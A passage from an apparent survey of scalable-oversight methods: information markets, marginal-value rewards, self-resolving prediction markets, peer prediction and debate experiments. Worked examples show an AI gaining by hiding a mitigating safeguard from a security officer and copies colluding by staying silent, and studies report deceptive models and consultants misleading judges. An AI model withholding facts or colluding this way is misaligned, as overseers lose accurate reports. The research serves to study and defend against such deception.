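The order of the offers also affected all three models' choices, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 made more mistakes when two passages with the same content had different prices. Asking a model to simulate an argument between a thorough character and a thrifty one reduced the errors. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found similar faults in newer models shopping for ordinary products. GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest item about 9% of the time when the price difference was small, and a product's position strongly affected choices in ways that differed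 between models.

When the buyer and seller are strangers, the seller also needs proof that the buyer's agent has forgotten. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that AI agents for both sides bargain inside secure hardware, which deletes everything if they don't reach a deal. Schlegel and Sun note that attackers have found ways to extract secrets from such hardware, for example by timing its use of memory. Yao, Barahimi and Ravi's *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) avoids the need to forget. In their scheme, the buyer computes relevance scores on encrypted documents, picks the best one without reading any of them, and receives the key when the seller receives the money. The odd password routine might well get a high relevance score, but the officer would not learn from the score that a safeguard makes the routine less worrying.

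### What a first look leaves out

Someone who rates an AI system's answers can read each answer before scoring it, so the inspection paradox does not limit her. But Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that the value of one fact depends on other facts, which she, like the Bazaar's buyers, may not have seen.

They measure the value of a message i, at price p, by comparing the best choice after reading it with x₀, the choice the judge would have made without it:

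$$V(i) = \max_x \mathbb{E}[U(x)\mid i] - \mathbb{E}[U(x_0)\mid i] - p.$$

Suppose the officer has to report a probability x that the update is flawed. Her utility is ln x if it is flawed and ln(1 − x) if it is sound, a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts. Values on this scale are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If messages are free, the report about the password routine is worth

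$$0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} + 0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} \approx 0.31.$$

| What the AI reports | Officer's probability | Value given what she has read | Value given both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Password routine only | 0.4 | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| Password routine and safeguard | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

If the officer pays by the third column, the AI earns most by hiding the safeguard. Yet someone who knew both facts would see that the password report alone had made her forecast slightly worse. (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the two gains as 1.39 and 0.69, which is what she gains if the update turns out to be flawed. Their formula averages over both outcomes and gives the smaller figures in the table.)

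An officer who understood these incentives could infer from the AI's silence that it was hiding the safeguard. Without the safeguard, her probability would have been 0.5, and the AI would have earned 0.51 by telling her that there wasn't one. In the model, however, she takes each message at face value, like the judge in feature debate.

For a forecast scored this way, with free messages, the ideal message given K brings the officer to her full-information posterior, but for other decisions it may not. If she only has to choose whether to install the update, using her earlier points, she would install it at a probability of either 0.1 or 0.2. If messages cost even a little, the ideal is then for the AI to say nothing. This leaves her probability 0.1 away from her full-information posterior but doesn't change her decision.

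### Inspecting before buying, at every level

One way to reveal the safeguard is to let another seller offer information about it. The officer's assistant could also consult the market about whether to buy the password report, then about whether to buy the information offered in response, and so on to any depth.

The simplest design uses each purchase only for the decision it was meant to inform. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show how this can go wrong with the example of a diner choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. Boiled legumes are the best meal, rice is less healthy, and raw legumes are toxic. Sellers offer the diner two free facts, that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. To help an assistant choose between these facts, another seller reveals that boiling removes the toxins. If the diner doesn't have that information when he chooses a meal, the assistant's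 best option is to pass on only the warning about legumes, so that he eats rice.

The recursive inspection protocol keeps all information bought at deeper levels available for later decisions, so the diner learns about boiling and eats boiled legumes.

Two assistants would be enough for the officer. Suppose each finding costs 0.05 points. A buying assistant decides whether to get her the password report. Before that, a checking assistant decides whether to get the buying assistant the safeguard report.

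1. The checking assistant reads both reports and sees that installing the update is worth 0.4 points on average. It also sees that the buying assistant, knowing only about the password routine, would buy that report and lead the officer to hold the update back. So it buys the safeguard report.
2. The buying assistant reads the password report, already knows about the safeguard, and decides that the password report isn't worth buying.
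3. The officer receives only the safeguard report and installs the update. After the one purchase, she is 0.35 points better off than if she had held it back.

With a single level of inspection, she would have paid for the password report and held back a good update. But someone who knew both facts from the start would have told her to install the update and buy nothing, which would have given her the full 0.4. The protocol's choices are therefore not always optimal given all the information on offer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh make the general point that, once a decision is known, it would always have been better to make it without paying for the information that led to it.

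The theorem states that recursive inspection gives the highest expected utility of any protocol in a certain class, as judged before the buyer knows what sellers will offer. In this class, a decision can use the offers made for the decisions further out and whatever the assistants bought at deeper levels, but not the offers the assistants rejected.

The proof does not account for the fact that a purchase can reveal something about information the buyer rejected. Suppose one seller asks 1,000 points for a report that settles whether the update is flawed, and another offers a blank page for free. An assistant could read the report, decline it, and take the blank page only if the update is flawed. If the officer knew this rule, she would hold back an update whenever she received a blank page. She would average 0.9 points per update and pay nothing. In the recursive protocol, she learns nothing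 from a blank page, so she installs every update and averages 0.7. The theorem's definition allows the assistant's rule, so the theorem needs a further condition that excludes such signaling.

The theorem also takes the offers as given and does not show that sellers will offer the facts the judge needs. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server for the protocol, whose possible uses include question-answering, product inspection and fact-checking. They consider it unsuitable for training AI systems because generating the information for training may require substantial resources, whereas a market seller can often retrieve information it already has.

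### Rewarding copies for correcting one another

For training, they propose to run many copies of the same model, all of which know K. The copies send messages in turn, and any copy may stay silent. After each message, the judge notes what she would now choose. At the end, she uses everything she has read to estimate how much each message improved her choice:

$$R_n = \mathbb{E}\left[U(x_n) - U(x_{n-1}) - p_n \mid \text{all messages}\right],$$

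where xₙ is her choice after message n and pₙ is the message's price. This is the marginal-value reward. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe it as a generalisation of market making to tasks other than forecasting yes-or-no questions. Unlike Adv's reward, it pays for a change of mind only if the change still looks like an improvement at the end.

With free messages, the officer's forecast gives these rewards, in nats:

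| First copy reports | Second copy reports | First copy's reward | Second copy's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password routine | Nothing | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Password routine | Safeguard | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Both facts | Nothing | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

If the first copy reports only the password routine, the second gains by adding the safeguard, and the first ends with a loss. The first copy therefore does best by reporting both facts immediately. If no other facts are relevant, the officer ends at 0.2 with no gap.

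The copies' total reward is highest when both keep quiet about the safeguard, so copies that cared about the total would hide it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh recognise that any fixed number of copies could collude in this way. They would keep calling on new copies until one expects to earn nothing by speaking, so that a newcomer can always break the collusion. But a newcomer that also cared about the total would stay silent. The scheme requires each copy to care only about its own reward, much as market making requires Adv to be myopic.

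### Messages that nobody gains by answering

The first copy has to consider which replies its message would prompt. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say that a reply extends the conversation if the judge, having just read it, thinks it is worth at least its price. A first message is inextensible if every reply that extends the conversation has an answer that also extends it and leaves the conversation inextensible. The chain has to end with a message that no reply can extend. The idea comes from debate, where the first speaker wants an argument that survives any rebuttal.

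Their equilibrium theorem assumes that no copy could gain by changing its message at any point in the conversation. In such an equilibrium:

- the first copy sends an inextensible message;
- every later copy stays silent;
- the first copy chooses the inextensible message that the judge values most after reading it.

The definition needs a small correction for this to work. After reading a free message, the judge picks whatever now looks best to her, so she cannot assign the message a negative value at that moment. Silence has a value of exactly zero. Under the definition as written, some reply therefore always extends the conversation, so the chain never ends and no message is inextensible. Requiring a value above zero solves this, because a free reply then counts only if it changes her choice to one she considers better.

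With that correction, and with free messages of any length, the mechanism would work as its designers want. Suppose the first message led the judge to a choice worse than the best one given K. Another copy could report all of K and earn a reward for the improvement, which nobody could reverse because there would be nothing left to report. The first copy would therefore send a message that led her to the best choice.

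But the whole of K has an infinite price, and smaller messages can also have prices, which can represent the judge's reading time. Suppose each fact now costs the officer 0.1 nats. Reporting the safeguard improves her forecast by only 0.09 nats, so a copy that reported it would lose 0.01. The first copy can therefore safely report the password routine alone and earn 0.21. The officer's forecast stays at 0.4, as it would have without the second copy.

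### When the truth is too expensive to defend

Prices can also keep a helpful message from reaching the judge. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's example, the judge must choose between two options, here called plans A and B. At every stage, the plan that looks better has an expected utility of 1 and the other has 0.

| What the judge knows | Better plan | Price of the latest message |
|---|---|---|
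| Her prior only | A | – |
| Message 1 | B | low |
| Messages 1 and 2 | A | low |
| Messages 1, 2 and 3 | B | 100 |
| All of K | B | infinite |

The best message for the judge is message 1, which is cheap and leads her to the right plan, B. Suppose the low price is 0.1. If one copy sends message 1, another can reply with message 2 and earn 0.9, leaving the first with −1.1. Message 3 would restore the case for B, but sending it costs 100 and gains only 1. The first copy therefore does best by sending nothing, and the judge chooses A.

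If message 3 cost less than 1, a copy would be willing to send it. Message 2 would then earn a negative reward, so nobody would send it, and the judge would choose B after reading message 1 alone. The price of message 3 therefore matters even though no copy would send it and the judge would never have to pay for it.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call the resulting loss the shortfall. If x* is the message the AI sends in equilibrium, the shortfall is

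$$\max_x \mathbb{E}[V(x)\mid K] - \mathbb{E}[V(x^*)\mid K],$$

where V(x) is the improvement from message x, less its price. In the example with the two plans, message 1 would be worth 0.9 and silence is worth 0, so the shortfall is 0.9.

They hope to prove that the shortfall never exceeds some measure of the cost of defending the right message, which they put at 100 in this example. They have not proved this bound or found a formula for the cost. A bound of 100 would guarantee nothing here, because the wrong plan costs the judge only 1. The bound would be useful only when the AI can defend the right message for less than the decision is worth.

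The officer's forecast shows another difficulty in finding the formula. Each fact is priced at 0.1 nats and neither is worth that, so the best message given K is silence. The AI instead sends the password report, which makes her forecast worse by 0.05 and costs her 0.1. The shortfall is about 0.15, which is more than the 0.1 price of the fact that would correct her. A valid bound would therefore have to account for both what she spends on the misleading message and the price of correcting it.

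Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh report no experiment that trains a model with the marginal-value reward. Pallavi Sudhir lists reinforcement learning from recursive information markets as current work.

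## Markets that pay for predicting a better-informed judgement

The marginal-value reward scores each message by what the judge believes after reading all of them. A prediction market can settle bets in a similar way. An ordinary market settles bets by the observed outcome, so it cannot handle questions whose answers nobody will observe, such as whether a policy caused a fall in crime. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes paying each trader according to a later forecast that draws on more information.

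### A market that settles itself

Traders arrive one at a time to forecast a yes-or-no question. Each has some private information, called her signal, and can see every earlier report. She states a probability, and the market then stops with a small probability α. The last k traders receive a flat fee. The final report, r, determines what everyone else earns. A trader who moves the market from q′ to q receives

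$$r\ln\frac{q}{q'}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q'}.$$

Suppose one trader moves the probability of a flaw from 0.1 to 0.4, a later one moves it to 0.2, and the final report is also 0.2. The first trader loses 0.05 and the second gains 0.09. Two copies of a model earned the same amounts under the marginal-value reward, the first for reporting the password routine and the second for then reporting the safeguard. The amounts match because the two formulas are identical when messages are free and forecasts are scored this way. But under the marginal-value reward a judge reads the evidence, while these traders see only one another's probabilities.

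If everyone reports honestly, the last trader's belief reflects every signal so far. A trader who believes 0.4 should expect the final report to be 0.4 on average. If she expected it to be higher, she would already have raised her estimate. Her average payment is highest when she reports the final report she expects, so she reports her belief.

However, her report also influences the last forecaster. Suppose each trader has run one test, which comes out positive for 70% of flawed updates and 30% of sound ones. If the market probability of a flaw is 0.8 and a trader's test is positive, her honest report is 0.90. If she pretends the test was negative, she can report 0.63, a bigger move from 0.8. The last forecaster will believe her and make a forecast that partly confirms her false report.

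| Later test results available to the last forecaster | Average payment for honesty | Average payment for the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.039 | 0.015 |
| Unlimited | 0.039 | −0.154 |

As more independent results come in, the lie has less effect on the final report, until lying is no longer profitable. For tests like these, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula gives k = 6 as enough at any market price. Paying the last k traders a flat fee ensures that every trader whose pay depends on the final report has at least k others after her. The stopping time is random, so no trader knows whether she is among the last k. An organiser who wanted to score about 20 traders would set α to 1/26.

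The proof assumes that the traders are risk-neutral Bayesians with a common prior, and that they all know this. Different signals must lead to different beliefs, so that later traders can infer an earlier trader's signal from that trader's report. The signals must be independent given the outcome, and no signal can be too weak or too strong. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium at every stage, with each trader believing the earlier reports were honest.

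The market has other equilibria. Everyone could repeat the same number, but they would earn nothing. Everyone could also swap the meanings of "yes" and "no", since no outside fact ties the reports to the question. Srinivasan and colleagues consider these equilibria less plausible and leave tests with real traders to future work.

### Whose posterior the price is

In the honest equilibrium, the final report is the probability obtained by conditioning the shared prior on all the traders' signals. This is a full-information posterior only for someone who shares that prior, and the information includes only what the traders collectively know.

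A security officer whose prior differs from the market's can sometimes convert the market price into her own posterior. She takes the log-odds of the price, subtracts the market's prior log-odds and adds her own. This works if she accepts the traders' view of how strong the evidence is. If she doesn't, the price is little help, because she never sees the evidence.

### Agreement without pooled information

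Honest traders can also agree on a price that doesn't reflect their combined information. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, see only their own result, and estimate the probability that the coins match. Each person's estimate is 1/2 whatever they see, so they can announce their estimates to each other forever without learning anything, even though their two results together show whether the coins match.

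The coins violate two of the assumptions behind the self-resolving market. Seeing heads leads to the same belief as seeing tails, so a report doesn't reveal the signal. And given that the coins match, either one determines the other, so the signals are not independent given the outcome.

The three clues to sabotage in the logs have the same structure, so three traders who each checked for one clue would all report their prior, whatever they found. The password routine and the safeguard are less extreme cases, but they also violate independence.

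Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two people with a common prior and finitely many possible observations will always reach agreement if they keep stating their probabilities and updating on what they hear. This can take several rounds, including some in which neither person's stated probability changes. Suppose the number 1 is drawn at random from 1 to 9, and the claim is that the number drawn is 3 or 4. Anna learns only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and Ben learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or equal to 9.

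1. Anna says 1/3, which rules out 7, 8 and 9.
2. Ben says 1/2, which rules out 5 and 6.
3. Anna says 1/3 again. Had the number been 4, she would now be certain, so this rules out 4.
4. Ben, left with 1, 2 and 3, moves to 1/3.

Anna's second statement changes Ben's mind even though she only repeats herself. In this case they reach the same conclusion as they would have by sharing their information directly, but the coin example shows that agreement doesn't guarantee this.

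Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call such failures rare. They find that the exchange reaches the pooled answer in a single step with probability 1. To see why, suppose the second coin lands heads 51% of the time. The first person now says 0.51 after seeing heads and 0.49 after seeing tails, so the second person can tell which one the first saw. But this relies on exact reports. If people round to the nearest 10%, both reports become 0.5 and the information is lost again.

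### Which claims a market can settle

Traders in a real market may also hold back information or bluff. Ostrovsky's *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (2012) allows for this in markets where the true value of a share is revealed after trading ends. His condition, separability, concerns how the value depends on what each trader sees. A share is non-separable if, under some prior, every trader expects the same value whatever she sees, but the actual value might be different. His standard example is the matching coins, taken from Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis.

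A share that pays if both coins land heads is separable. Anyone who sees tails knows it is worthless, so the traders can all get stuck at one value only if they already know what it pays. Shares in a total, such as the number of heads, are separable too.

For separable shares, Ostrovsky proves that the price approaches the pooled estimate in every equilibrium and under every prior. For any other share, there is some prior and some equilibrium in which the price does not approach that estimate. In outline, the proof for separable shares starts from the fact that an outsider watching the market must eventually settle into stable beliefs. If those beliefs still allowed two different values for the share, separability would mean that some trader could expect to profit by changing the price, and in equilibrium she would already have done so.

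Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) later found, in theory and in an experiment, that markets can fail to pool information about separable shares when traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike ambiguity. In that case, the opening price affects how much information the market reveals. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, point out that a small change in what traders know can make a separable share non-separable. They propose letting traders buy more information. As the price of information falls, nearly all shares satisfy a revised version of the separability condition. In the coin example, a trader could pay to look at the other coin and profit from being the only one who knows the answer.

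A related condition is whether signals are substitutes, each worth less to someone who already has the others, or complements, each worth more. In a two-coin example of complements from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), seeing one coin doesn't reduce a forecaster's expected squared error if she hasn't seen the other, but reduces it by 1/4 if she has. According to *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021), two people who agree are both close to the pooled answer if their signals are substitutes and remain so as the conversation narrows the possibilities.

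*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) limits how much information a conversation can leave out when people's private signals are substitutes. If n people talk until no one's signal alone would add more than ε of information about the answer, given what the conversation has revealed, then the information left out is at most nε. This limit doesn't hold for the coins because their signals aren't substitutes. Each adds nothing by itself, which would make the limit zero, but the two together give a full bit.

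An overseer cannot easily check either condition, because that requires knowing what the traders know and how it fits together. When an AI system has deliberately hidden a flaw, the evidence may well consist of details that look innocent on their own.

### Forecasting one researcher's judgement

If the target is a particular person's judgement, it is simpler to pay forecasters to predict it. Gooen, Lagerros and Van Nostrand tried this on Foretold, an online forecasting platform. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in books, chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that Britain's legal climate before the Industrial Revolution favoured industry more than the continent's did.

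She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first estimate, a distribution showing where she expected her probability to be after ten more hours of research. Nineteen forecasters, most from groups with an interest in forecasting, then predicted the distribution she would give after about 45 minutes of work. They earned more the further they beat the group's combined forecast. She picked eight of the ten claims at random and spent six hours on them, using the forecasters' sources and reasoning but not their numbers.

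On a logarithmic scale where 0 is perfect, the average of the forecasts scored about −0.5, roughly like giving a 70% probability to something that turns out to be true. Her own three-minute estimates scored about −4, like giving 5%. A second group, recruited from an online labour platform, did no better than her estimates, but they did not know whose judgement they were predicting.

The organisers estimated that using the 19 forecasters cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly and provided about 73% as much information for the same money, which works out at nearly nine tenths of the information she provided. Most of the gain came from the first two forecasts on each claim. The method could also cover many more claims than she had time to check. She might check only ten out of a hundred, because forecasters who don't know which ones she will check have to take all of them seriously.

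Eight claims and one researcher are a small sample. The organisers added the second group only after the first experiment ended, and doubled the payments once they saw that the scoring had been too harsh. Van Nostrand also read the forecasters' arguments before giving her verdicts, which may have drawn her towards their predictions.

The forecasters were scored on how well they predicted Van Nostrand's 45-minute guess about what she would think after ten hours of research, which nobody did. She spent three more hours on each of two claims and reconsidered the others a week later, and the organisers found her consistent. The scores therefore show that forecasters could predict her guess, but not that they could predict the opinion she would have reached after the full ten hours.

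### Paying for evidence as well as beliefs

The forecasters' sources helped Van Nostrand, but their scores depended only on their numbers. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, describe a market that pays for both. A trader can submit a probability, evidence, or both together. If q is the probability she gives to the outcome that turns out to be right, and q′ is the one the market gave it before her, she receives

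$$\beta\ln q-\beta'\ln q'.$$

The multiplier β falls as the quality of all the evidence in the market rises, and β′ is its value before she arrived. Since the logarithm of a probability is negative, a smaller multiplier means a smaller penalty. Suppose the market price is 0.5 and her evidence lowers the multiplier from 10 to 8. If she leaves the price unchanged, she earns 1.39 at no risk.

This could solve the problem in the two-coin example. Once the first person shows her coin, the second knows whether the coins match. This approach requires a quality score that rewards showing a coin that means nothing on its own.

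Hossain and colleagues prove that if the truth comes out later, a trader does best by reporting her true belief and all her evidence. On average, the evidence earns her the drop in the multiplier times the entropy of her belief, a measure of how uncertain she is. Conclusive evidence therefore earns almost nothing. Suppose the market stands at 0.1 and a trader has found a line of code that makes her 99.9% sure of a flaw. With the same multipliers, moving the price earns her 22.9 on average, and showing the line adds 0.016. The model assumes that submitting evidence takes no effort. If it took even a little, she would do better to move the price and keep the line of code to herself.

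The market can also settle from the evidence alone. In the main example, traders bet on which of two language models is better at a task, and the evidence consists of test questions. After K questions, a lottery picks the winner, favouring the model with more right answers. The lottery keeps traders from gaining much by submitting only the questions that suit their bets, but it has to be quite random. If one trader holds 10 of the 100 questions and the organiser wants to keep her influence on the odds below 0.05, then under the formula a model that answers every question correctly wins only 62% of the time against a rival that answers none.

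The price then forecasts the lottery rather than which model is better. Hossain and colleagues answer that the organiser can ignore the lottery's result and compare the scores, since the questions are the useful product. The comparison still counts every piece of evidence equally, so 60 questions that test the same skill would count 60 times unless the quality check removed them. They propose a language model to do this check, and traders can stake money to challenge its decisions.

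### Scoring models against one another

Peer prediction uses other people's answers in place of an answer key. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate, possibly much weaker model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after seeing another's. If A is the answer to score and B is the answer to predict, A earns

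$$\ln P(B\mid A)-\ln P(B).$$

If seeing A raises the expert's probability for B from 0.2 to 0.5, A earns 0.92. The expert never has to decide whether either answer is right.

In a talk on the method, Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle to illustrate how a better-informed person can predict other people's answers better than they can predict hers. The puzzle is to work out how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The obvious answer is 3, but the right one is 4. Someone who knows this can also guess that most people will say 3, while someone who says 3 is unlikely to foresee the answer 4.

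When all the models and the expert share a prior, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays anyone more. If their priors differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when the pool of models and experts is large and varied enough.

In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Retraining on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well. In other tests, judges did worse than chance at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answers it sees, so honest answers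 help it more and deceptive ones harm it more.

The method worked best in technical subjects. Across mathematical topics, the correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80. In the humanities it was 0.02, and in general knowledge it was −0.56, so less accurate answers tended to score higher. Scores for single answers correlated only weakly with correctness (0.19 at best, compared with 0.24 for the largest judge).

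Collusion is another weakness. With four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the models were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two models were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

Other work extends peer prediction to rankings, which developers often collect when people compare a model's answers. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) pay each person according to how many pairs of items she ranks in the same order as a randomly chosen peer. They prove that people do best by ranking honestly under several standard models of how people form rankings, even if they dislike risk.

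All these payments give an incentive for honesty only while someone is scoring the answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that a language model in everyday use makes plain statements and gets no reward for honest ones. Whether honesty learned under a scoring rule carries over to everyday use is a separate question.

Peer prediction also gives models the least incentive to share the facts an overseer most needs. As Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, a model earns nothing for reporting something unrelated to what any other participant knows. If only one AI system has read the code and found the safeguard, being scored against the others' answers gives it no reason to tell the officer. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group, so that no model can be sure it is the only one that knows, but they describe this as a heuristic rather than a robust solution.

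## Experiments in which a judge lacks what the debaters know

Experimenters can imitate the case in which only the AI systems have read the code. They give two debaters a short story, hide it from the judge, and ask her which of two answers to a question about the story is right. They can also ask people who have read the story the same question, to measure how well a fully informed judge would do.

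### A story the judge has not read

A simple ratio shows how much of the missing information a debate makes up for:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{assisted accuracy} - \text{unaided accuracy}}{\text{full-reading accuracy} - \text{unaided accuracy}}.$$

The share is 0 if the judge is right no more often than if she had guessed from the question alone, and 1 if she is right as often as someone who has read the whole story. It is negative if the debate misleads her.

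*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science-fiction stories about 28,000 characters long from QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions. Nineteen people, twelve of them students on a university debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could support their claims with short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for a randomly chosen answer that is wrong half the time.

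In an experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. They had almost no idea of the answer beforehand, so their unaided accuracy was about 50%. Michael and colleagues estimated that judges who read the whole story would be right about 92.5% of the time, because a few questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the key. Debate closed 80% of the gap between these two accuracies and consultancy closed 56%, although the judge in an average debate saw only 3.5% of the story.

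Many of the remaining errors came from evidence that nobody showed the judge. Among the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52% of consultancies, and the honest debater had left out something important in 46% of debates.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models. Their strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a model rated most persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo also served as one of the judges. The researchers collected 953 test verdicts from human judges, who were right 88% of the time after a debate. They did not test people who had read the full text, but the dataset's creators had measured 89% accuracy for such readers on a less strictly selected set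 of questions, so the ceiling is probably between 89% and 100%.

| Judge and method | Unaided | Assisted | Full reading | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael: human judge, human debate | 50% | 84% | 92.5% | 0.80 |
| Michael: human judge, human consultancy | 50% | 74% | 92.5% | 0.56 |
| Michael: human judge, GPT-4 debate | 50% | 78% | 92.5% | 0.66 |
| Michael: human judge, GPT-4 consultancy | 50% | 80% | 92.5% | 0.71 |
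| Khan: GPT-4-Turbo judge, AI debate | 48% | 76% | 92.5% | 0.62 |
| Khan: GPT-4-Turbo judge, AI consultancy | 48% | 54% | 92.5% | 0.13 |
| Khan: human judge, AI debate | 60% | 88% | 89–100% | 0.70–0.97 |
| Khan: human judge, AI consultancy | 60% | 78% | 89–100% | 0.45–0.62 |

In 2023, judges did well with GPT-4 as a consultant partly because its arguments for wrong answers were unconvincing. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Skilled human consultants deceived judges in 40% of the cases where they argued for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern among models. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive.

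*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four language models of varying strength acted as judges. In three of the tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. Every judge did best when it read the article, so the share recovered was always below 1. The share was above 0 for three judges, but the weakest, Gemma 7B, did no better after a debate than with the question alone.

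### Right verdicts and right probabilities

Like the market-making experiments, all three studies score verdicts against an answer key rather than an informed reader's belief. If an informed reader would give the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the judge gives it 0.55 after a debate, both get the question right, but their probabilities differ by 2.0 in log-odds.

Michael and colleagues asked their judges for probabilities, and these look less impressive than the verdicts. On a logarithmic scale, one bit separates an even guess from certainty of the right answer. Human debates improved judges' scores by 0.09 bits per round over an average of 2.7 rounds, or about a quarter of a bit in total. Debates between copies of GPT-4 improved them by 0.00 bits per round, even though the judges picked the right answer 78% of the time, because confident mistakes lowered their scores as much as correct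 verdicts raised them. Even after human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

Khan and colleagues' human judges were underconfident after debates. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and were right on 94% of those. Language-model judges were overconfident. They also tended to favour the answer in a certain position, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the experimenters swapped the two answers, with more than 98% confidence both times.

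None of these studies collected probabilities on the same questions from people who had read the whole text. Most later experiments also report only accuracy on labelled questions.

### When evidence misleads the judge

Khan and colleagues also tested what the quotations contributed. Judges were less accurate when debaters could only argue, and much more accurate when they could only quote, than when they could do both. Adding arguments to the quotations evidently helped the dishonest side more, at least with language models as judges.

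Quotations alone don't guarantee good judgments either. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, consultants revealed slightly more of the story per round than two debaters did together, but their judges still did worse than the debate judges, perhaps because no opponent could challenge the consultants' choice of quotations.

In a small experiment with Llama models, judges did worse when they had access to a fact-checker, although in theory a single check is enough to keep debaters honest in feature debate. The debaters had page-long descriptions of invented continents, and the judge had none. The judge could ask another model, which had the description, whether the text supported a particular claim, and that model could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The experiment covered 106 questions, with three debates on each.

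| Checks allowed | Dishonest side wins, larger judge (70B) | Dishonest side wins, smaller judge (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | – |

About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began with a misleading check on the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the description stated that someone had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether it was disputed. The checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered no, which made an essentially accurate claim look like a lie.

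The smaller judge more often checked something true but irrelevant that the dishonest debater had said, and then trusted that debater on everything else. This accounted for about 80% of its new mistakes. A better checker would remove many of the larger judge's errors, but the smaller judge also needed to choose better questions. (No judge answered from the question alone, so the experiment does not show how much of the larger judge's 98% accuracy without checks came from the debate.)

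### When the judge can already see everything

In the reading experiments, the judge could close most of the gap by reading the story. Reading does not help with a mathematical problem or a piece of code that she already has in front of her but cannot work out. Her unaided accuracy then equals her full-reading accuracy, so calculating the share recovered would mean dividing by zero. Any benefit from debate has to come from better reasoning about the same evidence.

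In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate had little benefit on text-only questions in mathematics, logic and science. GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better after a debate than alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B judged worse after a debate, perhaps because it was too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged worse, but it was judging copies of itself and so had no stronger model to learn from.

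Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a weaker judge. A stronger model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and the judge labelled it right or wrong. In the comparison condition, the stronger model then defended its solution unopposed. In the debate condition, a second copy of that model decided for itself whether the solution was right and argued for that view. The comparison condition was harder to beat than ordinary consultancy because neither copy had to defend an assigned answer.

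They measured the judge's labels by macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. They also reviewed the transcripts to see how often judges that reached the correct verdict had checked the claims.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
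| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
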